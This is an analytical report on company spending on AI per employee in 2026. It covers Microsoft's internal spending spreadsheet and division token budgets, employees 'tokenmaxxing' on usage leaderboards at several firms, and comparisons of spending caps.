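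At a big company, modest AI spending per person can overrun the software budget and still be small compared with payroll. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad*, Jue Wang of the consulting firm Bain gave the example of $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers. That is $48 million a year, which few managers had planned for. If those developers earned $180,000 each, it would be about 1% of their pay.

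### What companies spend on each employee

The newest billing data also come from Ramp. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the median firm among Ramp's customers spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026. Firms in the top 10% spent $801, and those in the top 1% spent $10,200.

Ramp has tested the idea that companies should spend as much on AI as on an engineer's salary. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found that the top 1% of firms were spending $7,449 per employee a month, less than half of an engineer's typical monthly salary, and that almost no company had reached the full amount. By October, the top 1% were spending more than $7,500, which is half the monthly pay of an engineer earning $180,000 a year. Some firms in that group may now spend more on AI than on salaries.

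These companies are unusual, though, because most have venture capital funding and work in technology, finance or technical services. Ramp's definition of AI spending also includes rented chips and other cloud infrastructure, according to TechInformed. A startup that pays for tokens to run its own product would have a high figure even if its employees hardly used AI. Microsoft's entries don't include that kind of spending.

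An average across all employees understates how much firms spend on each engineer. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. If a firm spent $801 a month per employee, and engineers made up a fifth of its staff but received 72% of the spending, it would spend about $2,900 a month on each engineer.

*How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of US executives from a broader range of businesses. Their firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. More than half expected to spend $200 or less per employee. In professional and business services, the expected average was $3,470. These amounts include hardware, training and IT support, so the Microsoft volunteers' median of $3,900 for AI use alone is high.

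| Group | Spending per person, as reported | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm in October (Kharazian) | $16.32 a month | $196 |
| Median user at a typical company (Jellyfish) | $81 a month | $970 |
| Average US firm, expected for 2026 (Barrero and colleagues) | $2,068 a year | $2,068 |
| Microsoft volunteers, median | $300 per 28 days | $3,900 |
| Top 10% of firms in October (Kharazian) | $801 a month | $9,600 |
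| CoreAI volunteers, median | $975 per 28 days | $12,700 |
| Top 1% of firms in October (Kharazian) | $10,200 a month | $122,000 |
| Median OpenAI researcher in mid-August | $600 a day | $156,000 to $219,000 |

The rows mix medians and averages, and the firms' figures count different things, so only the large gaps are meaningful. The Microsoft volunteers use much more AI than employees at an ordinary company, but far less than researchers at a company that develops AI.

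### Could AI overtake salaries by 2028?

In June 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that the cost of AI coding would exceed the average developer's salary by 2028, as developers use more tokens and more vendors charge by the token.

Microsoft's median AI spending of $3,900 would have to grow 46-fold to reach $180,000, or about fivefold every year until the end of 2028. CoreAI's median would have to triple every year. The threshold would be lower if Gartner meant developers worldwide, many of whom earn much less.

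Spending has grown that fast before. The median OpenAI researcher's spending rose from $50 to $600 a day in about four months, and the typical user's spending in Jellyfish's data rose 16-fold in ten months. But the Jellyfish increase started at $5 a month, and adding $76 to a monthly bill is far easier than multiplying a bill of several hundred dollars by 16.

Falling prices make the forecast harder to meet. The average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 41% from its March peak to $0.68 in early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. It fell another 21% in the month before Kharazian's November update. Businesses kept using more tokens, but their total AI spending rose only 1.65% in October. At that monthly rate, CoreAI's median spending would take more than 13 years to reach $180,000, although one month is a weak basis for a projection.

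## Usage dashboards and the inflation of token counts

Some of the AI spending in the spreadsheet may have gone to work that nobody needed. Microsoft has had an internal leaderboard of its heaviest token users since January 2026, and one engineer there has admitted wasting tokens to avoid looking like a light user. Employees at Meta, Amazon and Salesforce have described similar behavior.

Employees can inflate their token counts even when their company promises no reward for it. They see that the company counts tokens, conclude that managers care about the number, and notice that raising it takes less effort than getting more done. Amazon told staff that token statistics would not affect their performance evaluations, but several didn't believe it. "Managers are looking at it," one told the Financial Times, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Employees Are 'Tokenmaxxing' Due To Pressure To Use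 AI Tools* (2026).

Employees can easily inflate their token counts, and it is hard to prove that they did so on purpose. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) quotes a company founder who has seen engineers leave idle agents running, ask questions they could already answer, split work into needless steps and choose expensive models for trivial tasks. Each of these could also be the result of carelessness. GitLab's chief information officer told LeadDev that it is hard to know whether someone is sending a model a lot of text to climb a leaderboard or because the task requires it.

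### Goodhart's law and lines of code

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart originally made a narrower point about British monetary policy. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) recounts his observation that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone uses them for control. A high token count might at first identify engineers who have learned to use agents well, but once a leaderboard displays the count, a high one can also come from people who only want to look skilled.

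Software companies had the same trouble with lines of code, which managers once used to measure programmers' productivity. Lines were easy to count, but programmers could raise their totals with repetitive or throwaway code, and those who solved a problem concisely scored lower. Agarwal and colleagues note that the measure survived partly because a program's size is related closely enough to the effort of writing it to help estimate costs.

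Tokens are further removed from results than lines of code are. A line of code is at least something a programmer produced, while an agent consumes tokens whether or not it produces anything useful.

The token count was a weak measure of output at JetBrains even though the company set no spending target. Agarwal and colleagues compared the token use of 404 engineers with their commits (saved changes to the company's code) over five weeks. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th.

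This doesn't mean most of the tokens were wasted. In a separate survey at JetBrains, technical staff reported using coding agents for research, planning or other non-coding tasks in 89% of their evaluations, and such work may never lead to a commit. The researchers estimated that up to about two-fifths of token use did not vary with the week's commits, and they couldn't tell how much of that was useful.

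Two simulations also suggest that high token use is a poor sign of productivity. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026), agents told to get correct results at minimum cost spent far less than agents told to maximize token use, and performed slightly better. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) modeled teams of developers and agents. Token costs were highest relative to developer costs when the agents were least capable, because those agents needed more tokens to do the same work.

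In LeadDev's 2026 survey, 58% of respondents said their organization measured the impact of AI by token use, and 57% called this an ineffective way to gauge value.

### The Microsoft leaderboard

The Pragmatic Engineer reported in April 2026 that Microsoft's leaderboard was meant to encourage employees to use tokens and experiment with AI models. Distinguished engineers, who hold one of the company's highest technical ranks, were among the top five users even though people at that level had generally written little code. Vice presidents appeared in the top 10 and top 20 despite spending most of their days in meetings.

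Senior staff may rank high for innocent reasons. Agents let people write software between meetings, so those who had stopped programming may have started again. Senior staff also have more freedom to experiment and less reason to fear for their jobs. But a new employee who sees vice presidents near the top could easily conclude that the company values heavy use.

One Microsoft software engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer that they deliberately inflated their token count. The engineer was fairly new, worried about job security, and didn't want to be seen as someone who "uses too little AI". Besides the leaderboard, which they had no interest in topping, other internal dashboards tracked employees' AI use and the share of code that AI had written.

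The engineer described three methods:

- They asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, although this took about ten times as long as looking up the answer.
- They had an agent prototype a feature they never intended to build, asked for a few changes and threw it away.
- They used an agent even for tasks they could do much faster by hand, then watched it fail.

These habits could raise an entry in the spreadsheet. If each discarded prototype used as many tokens as the hypothetical session on GPT-5.6 Sol, making two a week would have added about $113 over 28 days at the price that applied for most of August. That is more than a third of the $300 median.

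A single anonymous account can show that padding happened and why someone did it, but not how common it was or what it cost Microsoft. The account is fairly believable because the engineer described specific methods and had nothing obvious to gain from admitting to them. Still, a person who agrees to talk to a reporter about tokenmaxxing may not be typical.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in June that there was a lot of tokenmaxxing at the company and admitted to doing it himself, according to *微软叫停Tokenmaxxing！预算卡死，超限自负* (听雨, 2026). He reportedly found it addictive to watch his own usage numbers rise. His comments give some support to the idea that tokenmaxxing was widespread, though he may have used the word loosely to mean enthusiastic use rather than deliberate waste.

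According to Ynetnews, Microsoft's Copilot dashboards were a way to track adoption but came to resemble a leaderboard for some employees. LeadDev claimed in its subtitle that Microsoft "killed" its leaderboard. LeadDev's only evidence is Parikh's email disowning tokenmaxxing, and the passages it quotes from the email don't mention a leaderboard.

### Displays at other companies

The displays at four other companies differed in what they showed and in how easily employees could get away with padding.

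| Company | What employees saw | What encouraged padding | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The top 250 token users, with titles | Competition for rank | Colleagues could read the prompts |
| Amazon | A ranking by use of Kiro, its AI coding tool | Badges, and pressure to use AI more | No check reported before it closed |
| Salesforce | Their own spending and that of any colleague | A minimum expected amount | A spending limit that employees could override |
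| Shopify | Each person's token spending | Early celebration of the heaviest users | Automatic cut-offs, and questions for top spenders |

A Meta employee independently built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" using company data. It awarded titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". The top user averaged 281 billion tokens over 30 days, about 400 times the average for the 85,000 employees the leaderboard covered. The Decoder reported that some people left agents running for hours just to raise their numbers.

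Engineers at Meta told The Pragmatic Engineer that people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. Colleagues could open their prompts, which made this obvious. The engineers also blamed some service outages on carelessly generated code. One long-serving engineer speculated that Meta wanted the extra activity as training data for its next coding model.

Claudeonomics, a dashboard created by a Meta employee, closed two days after The Information reported on it. Munis (2026), *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that the closing notice gave the sharing of the dashboard's data outside the company as the reason and didn't mention waste. Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked. The company kept a separate official dashboard for software engineers, and by September it had told engineers that it would not use token counts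 to evaluate their impact.

Amazon's KiroRank was also built by employees. It awarded badges that appeared beside people's names in the company directory, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026). One employee was told in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. They then cheated by automating prompts unrelated to their job, which they called "the most fun I've had at work", according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026).

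Amazon closed its KiroRank leaderboard around the beginning of June. The company said the project had achieved its goal of making employees aware of AI tools, but several employees told 404 Media they suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that the leaderboard had raised costs because people inflated their token use, according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*.

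Amazon described KiroRank as an unofficial test version, and said it neither required teams to use AI tools nor tracked their use. That is hard to reconcile with its reported target for more than 80% of developers to use AI every week, which it could not check without tracking use. Amazon has since adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* says counts how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This measure is harder to inflate with idle agents, though someone still has to decide which code is meaningful.

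At Salesforce, a small program on engineers' computers showed their AI spending, updated every 15 minutes, beside the minimum the company expected. In April the minimum was $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Together these come to about $156 per 28 days, more than the $134 median for Microsoft's sales organization.

Some Salesforce developers met the target by asking an agent to build products unrelated to their jobs. Others looked up colleagues' spending and aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone did that, the average would keep rising without any increase in useful work. If everyone spent 5% more than the previous month's average, the average would double in just over 14 months.

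Salesforce also gives digital badges for completing AI courses, and a leaderboard lets staff "click to see who" has not earned them, according to 404 Media's *Salesforce’s Internal AI Leaderboard Has Teams Competing for Little Trophies*. A spokesperson said the boards were not related to performance, but employees worried that they would be. Employees can't earn a course badge by leaving an agent running, but the badge doesn't show that they use AI well at work either.

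Shopify's leaderboard dates from 2025 and is the earliest that The Pragmatic Engineer knows of. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, at first celebrated the heaviest users, then renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Spending also appears on employees' internal profiles. If an employee's spending jumps within a day, Shopify can cut off their access, which the employee can restore if the spending was intentional.

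### What encouraged waste and what caught it

Rankings and minimums both caused trouble, but they affect different people. A ranking mainly tempts those who could plausibly reach the top, and some of them will go to extremes. A minimum puts pressure on light users, including those whose jobs offer few good uses for AI. The Microsoft engineer felt the same pressure without a published minimum, because they feared someone would notice a low number.

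Job insecurity probably made both worse. Several people who admitted to padding were worried about reviews or layoffs. Removing the titles and badges would not have helped the new Microsoft engineer, who wasn't competing for them.

Automatic cut-offs work well against accidental spending. If a runaway process produced the $28,000 entry in a few days, a system like Shopify's could have stopped it on the first day. It might never have stopped someone who spent a steady $1,000 a day, and it would not keep anyone from building and discarding two prototypes a week.

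To catch deliberate padding, someone has to ask what the tokens were for. Thawar asks Shopify's top spenders, which should make pointless use embarrassing. He has also found cost per token more useful to look at than total spending, because the people with the highest cost per token were often doing interesting, in-depth work. Meta employees could read one another's prompts, but this did little good because nobody was responsible for following up.

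The evidence for Shopify's success comes mainly from Thawar, who runs the program. He could also miss moderate padding because he talks to the people at the top.

Strict limits can distort behavior in the opposite direction. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that talked with more than 50 companies, found employees who drafted their ideas in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where use was unmetered, before switching to Claude or Codex. This saved their token allowance but left some of their AI use uncounted. A cybersecurity company instead lets employees keep working when they exceed their allowance, and alerts their managers, who then talk with them.

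SemiAnalysis thinks the most famous cases of tokenmaxxing resulted from poor incentives and lax oversight that it didn't find at other companies. This helps correct the headlines, but companies probably wouldn't volunteer that their staff waste tokens, and managers may not know. SemiAnalysis also sells forecasts of AI spending and argues that demand will keep growing.

### The case for showing usage

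The best argument for a usage display is that people often don't try new tools without a push. The analyst Gil Luria, who was also worried about tokenmaxxing, thought most people need an incentive to change their habits. "Humans are rigid in how they do things," he told Fortune (Roytburg 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*).

Data from Microsoft suggest there was something to gain. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 software engineers in the company's Cloud and AI organization for 43 weeks in 2025. The engineers didn't use Copilot in about a third of the weeks studied. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, compared different weeks for the same engineer and adjusted for time spent coding and browsing the web.

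| Copilot use in a week | Interactions | Pull requests completed, compared with weeks of no use |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 to 41 | +21% |
| Moderate | 42 to 164 | +39% |
| High | 165 or more | +41% |

About half of the gain came with the first few dozen interactions, and going from moderate to high use added almost nothing. If the relationship is causal, Microsoft had good reason to get engineers started with Copilot but little reason to celebrate the heaviest users.

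The researchers could not run a randomized experiment, so the result may reflect engineers using Copilot more in weeks when their tasks were easier to finish. They did rule out some other explanations. For example, using AI in Word, Excel or Teams did not predict more pull requests, so the result doesn't simply reflect weeks when people were enthusiastic about AI. The study ended before the leaderboard began and counted interactions rather than tokens, so heavy use of agents in 2026 could have a different effect.

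A display can also help employees learn from one another. Conaway, of Google's DORA research program on software delivery, suggests in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (2026) that companies could use token counts to find people with unusually effective methods and ask them to teach their colleagues. But competing for rank gives people a reason to keep their best methods to themselves, and DORA has heard of developers doing so. Conaway concludes that the drawbacks of leaderboards outweigh the benefits and recommends measuring token use by team, application or type of task instead of by person.

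Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has made a stronger case for heavy spending. He said there should be no limit because his best engineer used tokens worth as much as the engineer's salary and was "5x to 10x more productive". One exceptional engineer is weak evidence for encouraging everyone to spend more. Bosworth gave no measurements, and his best engineer might have produced far more than colleagues anyway.

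A record of each person's spending also lets a company detect runaway agents. Shopify has found both runaway agents and faults in its own systems through its cut-offs. A company can monitor for sudden jumps in spending without a public ranking that shows employees one another's totals.

A usage dashboard therefore seems most useful early on, when many employees have never tried the tools. LeadDev quotes Ankit Jain, the founder who listed the signs of padding, as saying that the mistake was to let a measure meant to get people started become a way to judge their performance.

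### What the spreadsheet's dollar column adds

The pay spreadsheet lets employees compare AI spending without knowing who spent what. Because the entries are anonymous, nobody earns a badge for a $28,000 entry, and a manager can't tell whom to question about a $5 one. Employees therefore have much less reason to inflate their spending for the spreadsheet than for a leaderboard. In a small group, though, someone might recognize a colleague by their division, level and pay.

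The spreadsheet could still influence people by suggesting what is normal. A CoreAI engineer who spends $100 may feel behind after seeing a median of $975, just as Salesforce developers adjusted their use to match their colleagues'. The other columns weaken this effect because they show no clear reward for spending more.

Showing dollars instead of tokens also changes which padding works best. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices earlier in August, $1 bought 2 million cached tokens but only about 33,000 output tokens. On a leaderboard that counts all tokens equally, the cheapest way to climb is to keep resending a long conversation. When the dashboard shows dollars, using an expensive model raises the total faster. The choice of measure makes little difference for people who aren't gaming it. At JetBrains, ranking engineers by tokens or by cost put them in almost the same order.

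Showing AI use in dollars may also remind people that it costs the company money, and lead them to ask what a large bill paid for rather than see a large token count as an achievement.

The leaderboard and other dashboards could have caused much of the spending recorded in the new column, but the column itself can't have, since most of that spending took place before employees compared their entries. If one in five of the people who filled in the column had doubled their spending through padding, and they were spread evenly from light to heavy users, the median without the padding would be about $260 instead of $300. Tokenmaxxing on that scale would waste a good deal of money but wouldn't much change the estimate of what employees typically use.

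### Why a tracker would need agreement in Germany

In Germany, wherever employees have elected a works council, Microsoft would need the council's agreement before introducing a tool that shows each employee's AI spending. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils this right of co-determination. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

The rule covers the "introduction and use" of technical devices intended to monitor employees' behavior or performance, as quoted by the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament. Hornung and Lurtz (2018) explain in a guide to workplace agreements on technology that the courts apply the rule to any device capable of such monitoring. It can therefore cover a tool meant only to control costs, which a literal reading might exclude. TNW dates this interpretation to a 1975 ruling by the Federal Labour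 Court and says it has since been applied even to spreadsheets and calendars.

A tracker that assigns an AI cost to each employee easily meets that test. It records how much someone uses a work tool, and a manager could compare that use with a colleague's or follow it over time. Microsoft describes its tool as in early testing, but that would probably make no difference, because the statute covers introducing a device as well as using it. GitHub's reports on individual Copilot users could raise the same issue.

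If an employer goes ahead without agreement, the works council can demand that it stop. The Federal Labour Court held in its *Beschluss vom 23. März 2021* that the council can use this claim to end the unlawful situation but not to undo its consequences. A works council could therefore use it to have an unauthorized tracker switched off.

Some employers think the rule is too broad. Bitkom (2021), the German digital industry's trade association, asked lawmakers to limit it to its original purpose. The courts' test does cover many ordinary programs that employers did not buy to monitor staff.

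The requirement could also help employers that track tokens. Amazon's staff didn't trust its assurance that token counts would not affect their evaluations. A German works agreement is legally binding, and it could forbid managers to use the counts in reviews or let them see only team totals. Employees would then have less reason to fear low counts or to inflate them.

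## Microsoft's limits on AI spending

Microsoft began limiting its employees' AI spending months before the pay spreadsheet became public. By August 26, 2026, when the first articles about the spreadsheet appeared, the company had canceled most Claude Code licenses in one large division, set token budget targets for its divisions, and chosen a cheaper default model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Microsoft gives thousands of employees access to Claude Code |
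| Early March 2026 | Nadella asks at an investor conference why "we" spend so many tokens |
| Mid-May | The Verge reports that Microsoft is canceling most Claude Code licenses in Experiences and Devices |
| Mid-June | Nadella warns that tokens have to be worth their cost |
| June 30 | Deadline for the division's engineers to stop using Claude Code |
| July | Token budget targets are in force |
| August 4 | 404 Media reports Parikh's email about tokenmaxxing |
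| August 26 | The first articles about the spreadsheet and its $28,000 entry appear |

### Did the $28,000 entry cause a crackdown?

Several outlets linked the limits to the highest entry in the spreadsheet. TechRadar wrote in its headline that Microsoft was cracking down "after one worker spent $28,000". Edison claimed in the summary of the Gadget Review article that this spending prompted the token budgets and the switch to GPT-5.6 Sol. Bada (2026), in *28 000 dollars d'IA en 28 jours*, described it as the last straw, and Landymore thought the timing of the limits was "perhaps no coincidence".

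The story can't have caused the limits, because it came out about three weeks after Parikh's email and more than a month after the targets took effect. Two of the articles claiming that it did also indicate that the email came first. Landymore dates the email to early August, and TechRadar introduces its quotation from it with the word "previously".

Microsoft might still have noticed the employee's spending before it appeared in the spreadsheet, but the spending could have prompted the targets only if it happened in June or earlier. Most entries probably describe July and August, and a 28-day period ending on August 4 would have started on July 8, when the targets already applied. A link to the email is harder to rule out by dates alone, but none of the quoted passages mentions an individual. The employee also worked in Customer and Partner Solutions, while Parikh runs CoreAI. No outlet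 offers evidence of a connection.

Microsoft's effort to limit AI spending may well have influenced the spreadsheet, rather than the reverse. Microsoft told employees in its Copilot guidance that they could track their own AI spending, and the spreadsheet's new column was for a figure from the company's tracking tool. If Microsoft built the tool to control costs, that effort made the column possible.

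### The end of Claude Code in Experiences and Devices

Microsoft opened Claude Code to developers, project managers and designers, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*. About five months later, the company told engineers in Experiences and Devices, the division behind Windows, Office and Teams, to move to Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line.

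The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses and pushes developers back* gives strategic consolidation as the official reason for the change, but cites sources who said that saving money at the end of the fiscal year was a major reason. The June 30 deadline fits the sources' account because it was the last day of Microsoft's fiscal year. Both reasons could be true. Copilot CLI lacked some of Claude Code's features and was less popular with Microsoft's engineers, so making them use it put pressure on GitHub to improve it.

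Angelo reported that the decision left Microsoft's larger deal with Anthropic in place. Under that deal, Microsoft is to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure.

It is unclear how much money the switch saved, because Copilot also offers Claude models and Microsoft may owe Anthropic a fee when employees use them. An engineer who moved to Copilot CLI and kept choosing Claude Opus 5 might have saved the company little. The switch also didn't limit how much AI anyone could use, though it moved more of that use into a product that Microsoft can measure itself.

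If the tracking tool counts only Copilot, it would not have recorded an engineer's Claude Code use in May but would have recorded the same work done in Copilot in July. Some of the spreadsheet's $250 median for Experiences and Devices may therefore reflect a change of tool rather than growing use.

### Nadella's test for spending

Nadella questioned token use before any of these limits became public. "Why are we spending so many tokens on all this?" he asked at a Morgan Stanley conference, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (2026). He expected companies to save tokens by having models call ordinary software for some of the work.

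In June, Nadella said that the cost of gaining a little more productivity has to equal "the marginal cost of the token", in an interview quoted by The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella admits he's a token-maxer, too*. Both halves of that comparison are costs, but he presumably meant the usual rule in economics that you should keep spending until the last dollar brings in only a dollar of benefit.

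That rule is stricter than requiring AI to pay for itself overall, since total spending can be worthwhile even if the last part of it brings in almost nothing. The study of Microsoft engineers' Copilot use in 2025 similarly found that output barely rose when use went from moderate to high.

The test is hard to apply because nobody at Microsoft can see what an employee's last few dollars produced. Nadella advised against using the most powerful models for everyday problems. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly* (Okemwa, 2026) presents this as advice to Microsoft's own staff. But in the same interview, Nadella predicted that developers would oversee hundreds or thousands of agents instead of writing code, which would use an enormous number of tokens even if each agent ran on a cheap model.

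### Division budget targets

Parikh told employees in an email that Microsoft would manage token spending "with the same discipline we apply to every other critical resource", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*. According to updated Copilot guidance linked in the email, each division had an "AI token budget target" as of July 2026.

TNW's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* calls these targets caps, and 404 Media reported new limits on engineers' spending. The quoted guidance is milder. It reads, "There is no target spend value being shared at this time," and then gives the range that many engineers spend. Each division presumably has a target figure, but Microsoft hasn't told employees what it is. None of the coverage describes a fixed limit for individuals or what happens when a division exceeds its target.

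A division target makes one executive responsible for the division's total spending and lets them decide how to meet the target. The executive could ask heavy users what they are using AI for, recommend cheaper models or argue for a larger budget. This suits an organization where a few people may have good reasons to spend thousands of dollars but most do not.

Employees have little reason to think about a division's AI spending target unless managers pass it down to teams, because no single employee has much effect on the total. In a division of 10,000 people who average $1,000 each per 28 days, AI spending comes to $10 million. Even the person who reported $28,000 would account for less than 0.3% of it.

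A price cut can also loosen a target without anyone deciding to. If Microsoft sets the targets in dollars at list price, OpenAI's price cut on August 21 let a division that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol do about 35% more of the same work within the same budget. Price changes would not affect a target set in tokens, but that target would count tokens from small and expensive models equally, so it would give nobody a reason to choose the cheaper model.

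Reorganizations also complicate the targets. Experiences and Devices has had no single head since July 1, when four executives began reporting directly to Nadella. The targets date from the same month, so each of the four may have a separate target, or they may share one for which none of them is fully responsible.

### Letting employees see what they spend

Employees can look up their own AI spending, but they have no individual target to judge it against. They can only compare it with the range in the guidance, from hundreds to a few thousand dollars a month. An engineer who sees $2,500 may conclude that this is normal, and one who sees $80 may conclude that they should use more AI.

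The display helps most with accidental spending, but only if someone checks it. An engineer who looks once a month could miss a runaway agent for weeks. Shopify's automatic cut-offs work without anyone watching, and Microsoft is not known to have anything similar for its staff.

Some AI spending may not count toward any employee's total. According to TechRadar, Amazon spent $1.8 million, far more than it had planned, on an internal deployment of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model that matched authors' details with product listings. If an automated system like this runs under its own account, its cost would not appear on any employee's dashboard. A division's target would include the cost if the division counts such systems.

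### GPT-5.6 as the default model

Microsoft also made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the default for internal use. Most outlets call it cheaper without naming the model it replaced. Landymore specifies GPT-5.6 Sol and says it uses fewer tokens, which can save money even if each token costs more.

The saving depends on which model employees used before. At the prices in force when the email became public, the hypothetical agent session cost $14.13 on Sol, 46% less than on Claude Fable 5 but 8% more than on Claude Opus 5. Sol would have saved money over Opus 5 only if it needed at least 7% fewer tokens for the same job. The price cut later that month made Sol 20% cheaper than Opus 5 for the same number of tokens.

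Sol was also far more expensive than the cheapest choice. The session would have cost $5.65 on GPT-5.6 Terra and $0.57 on Luna. Microsoft may have judged that these smaller models were too weak for everyday engineering, or that employees would switch away from a default that often failed.

A default only affects people who don't choose their own model, and heavy users are probably the most likely to choose. The top tenth of the volunteers account for 60% of all spending, according to the estimates based on the lognormal curve. If the new default halved costs for everyone else and the top tenth ignored it, the total would fall by 20%. The quoted email doesn't forbid employees from picking a more expensive model.

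Microsoft is more selective about using large models in its own products. *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (Suleyman, 2026) describes a security system in which a small Microsoft model can handle up to 90% of the tasks and leaves the hardest 10% to a larger model, GPT-5.4. The combination beat Anthropic's Mythos model by 12 percentage points on a cybersecurity benchmark, at half the cost.

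If engineers had sent 90% of their sessions to Luna and 10% to Sol, the average session would have cost about $1.93 in early August, 86% less than on Sol alone. This estimate is optimistic, since Luna would fail at some tasks and someone would have to repeat them on Sol. But it suggests that choosing a model for each task can save far more than setting a single default.

In a post on July 29, six days before the report of Parikh's email, Suleyman called token efficiency "the next big focus across the industry". Nadella promoted Microsoft's cheaper models to investors on the same day. The email thus followed a public push for efficiency by Microsoft's leaders, which is a more plausible background for it than one employee's bill.

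### Can Microsoft afford its own AI?

The anonymous employee who gave the email to 404 Media called the budgets "the ultimate admission" that Microsoft can't afford to let its own staff use its AI products without limits, according to TNW.

This is not literally true. If all 223,000 employees used as much AI as the estimated mean for the volunteers, which is surely an overestimate, the list price would be about $2.9 billion a year. That is less than 2% of Microsoft's operating income for the fiscal year that ended in June, which was more than $155 billion.

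A better version of the criticism starts with Microsoft telling customers that AI brings in more than it costs. If that is true, a company that gets AI at cost should have the least reason to limit it. Microsoft's limits are some evidence that part of its employees' use isn't worth the money, and customers who pay full price should expect at least as much waste.

Parikh answered that Microsoft wanted "more impact per token" and was not trying to reduce token use. He also wrote that he didn't want to slow the company's progress toward becoming "AI-first". This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Microsoft has lost faith in AI, because a company can think a tool is valuable and still object to people using it to convert files or climb a leaderboard.

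However, impact per token has a flaw that Nadella's test avoids. Suppose one $10 session produces $1,000 of value and another $10 session produces $30. Dropping the second session raises the average value per dollar but costs the company $20. Someone trying to maximize the ratio would give up many modest but worthwhile uses. Parikh probably didn't mean the phrase that precisely, and Microsoft has not said how it would measure impact.

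Microsoft also sells the kind of spending controls it has introduced for its staff. On a call with investors in July, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said every company would need "observability of token spend and the manageability of token spend", and recommended a Microsoft 365 package that provides both.

### The shortage of computing capacity

Microsoft is short of computing capacity rather than money. TechRadar found the restrictions surprising because the company had just reported another excellent quarter and should have money to spend on AI, but according to the transcript of the July call (Microsoft, 2026), customers want more capacity than Microsoft can supply. Hood called the imbalance "relatively extreme" and said that when engineers free up capacity, Microsoft sells it within the same quarter.

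She had explained in January that Microsoft supplies AI chips first to its own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to its research and development, and gives the rest to Azure's customers. If all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure, she said, Azure's revenue would have grown by more than 40%. In April, Microsoft told investors to expect shortages through at least the end of 2026.

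The company has defended these priorities even when they cost it sales. According to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, Nadella told investors in October 2025 that Microsoft had to fund its own research and models, and that whenever it turned business away, he felt better the next day.

None of these statements mentions capacity set aside for employees' everyday AI use. An engineer's Copilot sessions could count as use of a Microsoft product, research and development, or both, and the company doesn't publish a separate figure for employees' use. The calls therefore show that Microsoft reserves chips for its own purposes, but not how many its staff use through coding agents.

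Because of the shortage, for much of the time the entries cover, employees' agents probably occupied chips that customers would otherwise have rented. The real cost of a $300 entry may therefore have been closer to $300 than to the price of the electricity. This doesn't always hold, since demand falls at night and some models may run on other companies' hardware. But a shortage gives Microsoft a good reason to discourage pointless use in a record year.

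### Limits at other companies

Uber's cap of $1,500 a month per employee, reported by ITPro, equals about $1,380 per 28 days and is much stricter than any known limit at Microsoft. On the lognormal curve, roughly one in six of the Microsoft volunteers would have exceeded it, and holding them to it would have cut the group's total spending almost in half. The cap would not have affected the median volunteer, who spent $300, or the typical CoreAI volunteer, who spent $975.

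Uber's cap would have stopped the spending behind the $28,000 entry on its second day if it was steady. But the cap applies equally to a runaway process and to an engineer whose agents are doing the work of two people. It also gives Uber's employees a reason to move their work to any tool it doesn't cover.

In June, Accenture warned staff to use less AI for basic work because of "soaring token spend". The warning targets waste more directly than a dollar limit does, since turning a PDF into slides is a poor use of an agent at any price. But it works only if people recognize their own tasks as trivial, and someone with a tedious file to convert may not.

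| Company | Kind of limit | Known individual limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Budget targets for divisions | None | Individuals barely affect the total |
| Uber | Monthly cap | $1,500 | Blocks useful work along with waste |
| Accenture | Warning about basic tasks | None | Staff decide what counts as basic |

404 Media described Microsoft as one of the last major companies to rein in AI spending. TNW lists AT&T, Meta, Walmart and Amazon among the companies that began to cap or slow their employees' AI use. It says Adobe, Atlassian and Citi introduced similar restrictions or started showing staff what they spend. The causes were similar across companies. TNW reports that token prices have fallen about 98% since late 2022, while companies' AI bills have tripled. If both figures cover the same period, companies now use about 150 times as many tokens.

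### September to December 2026

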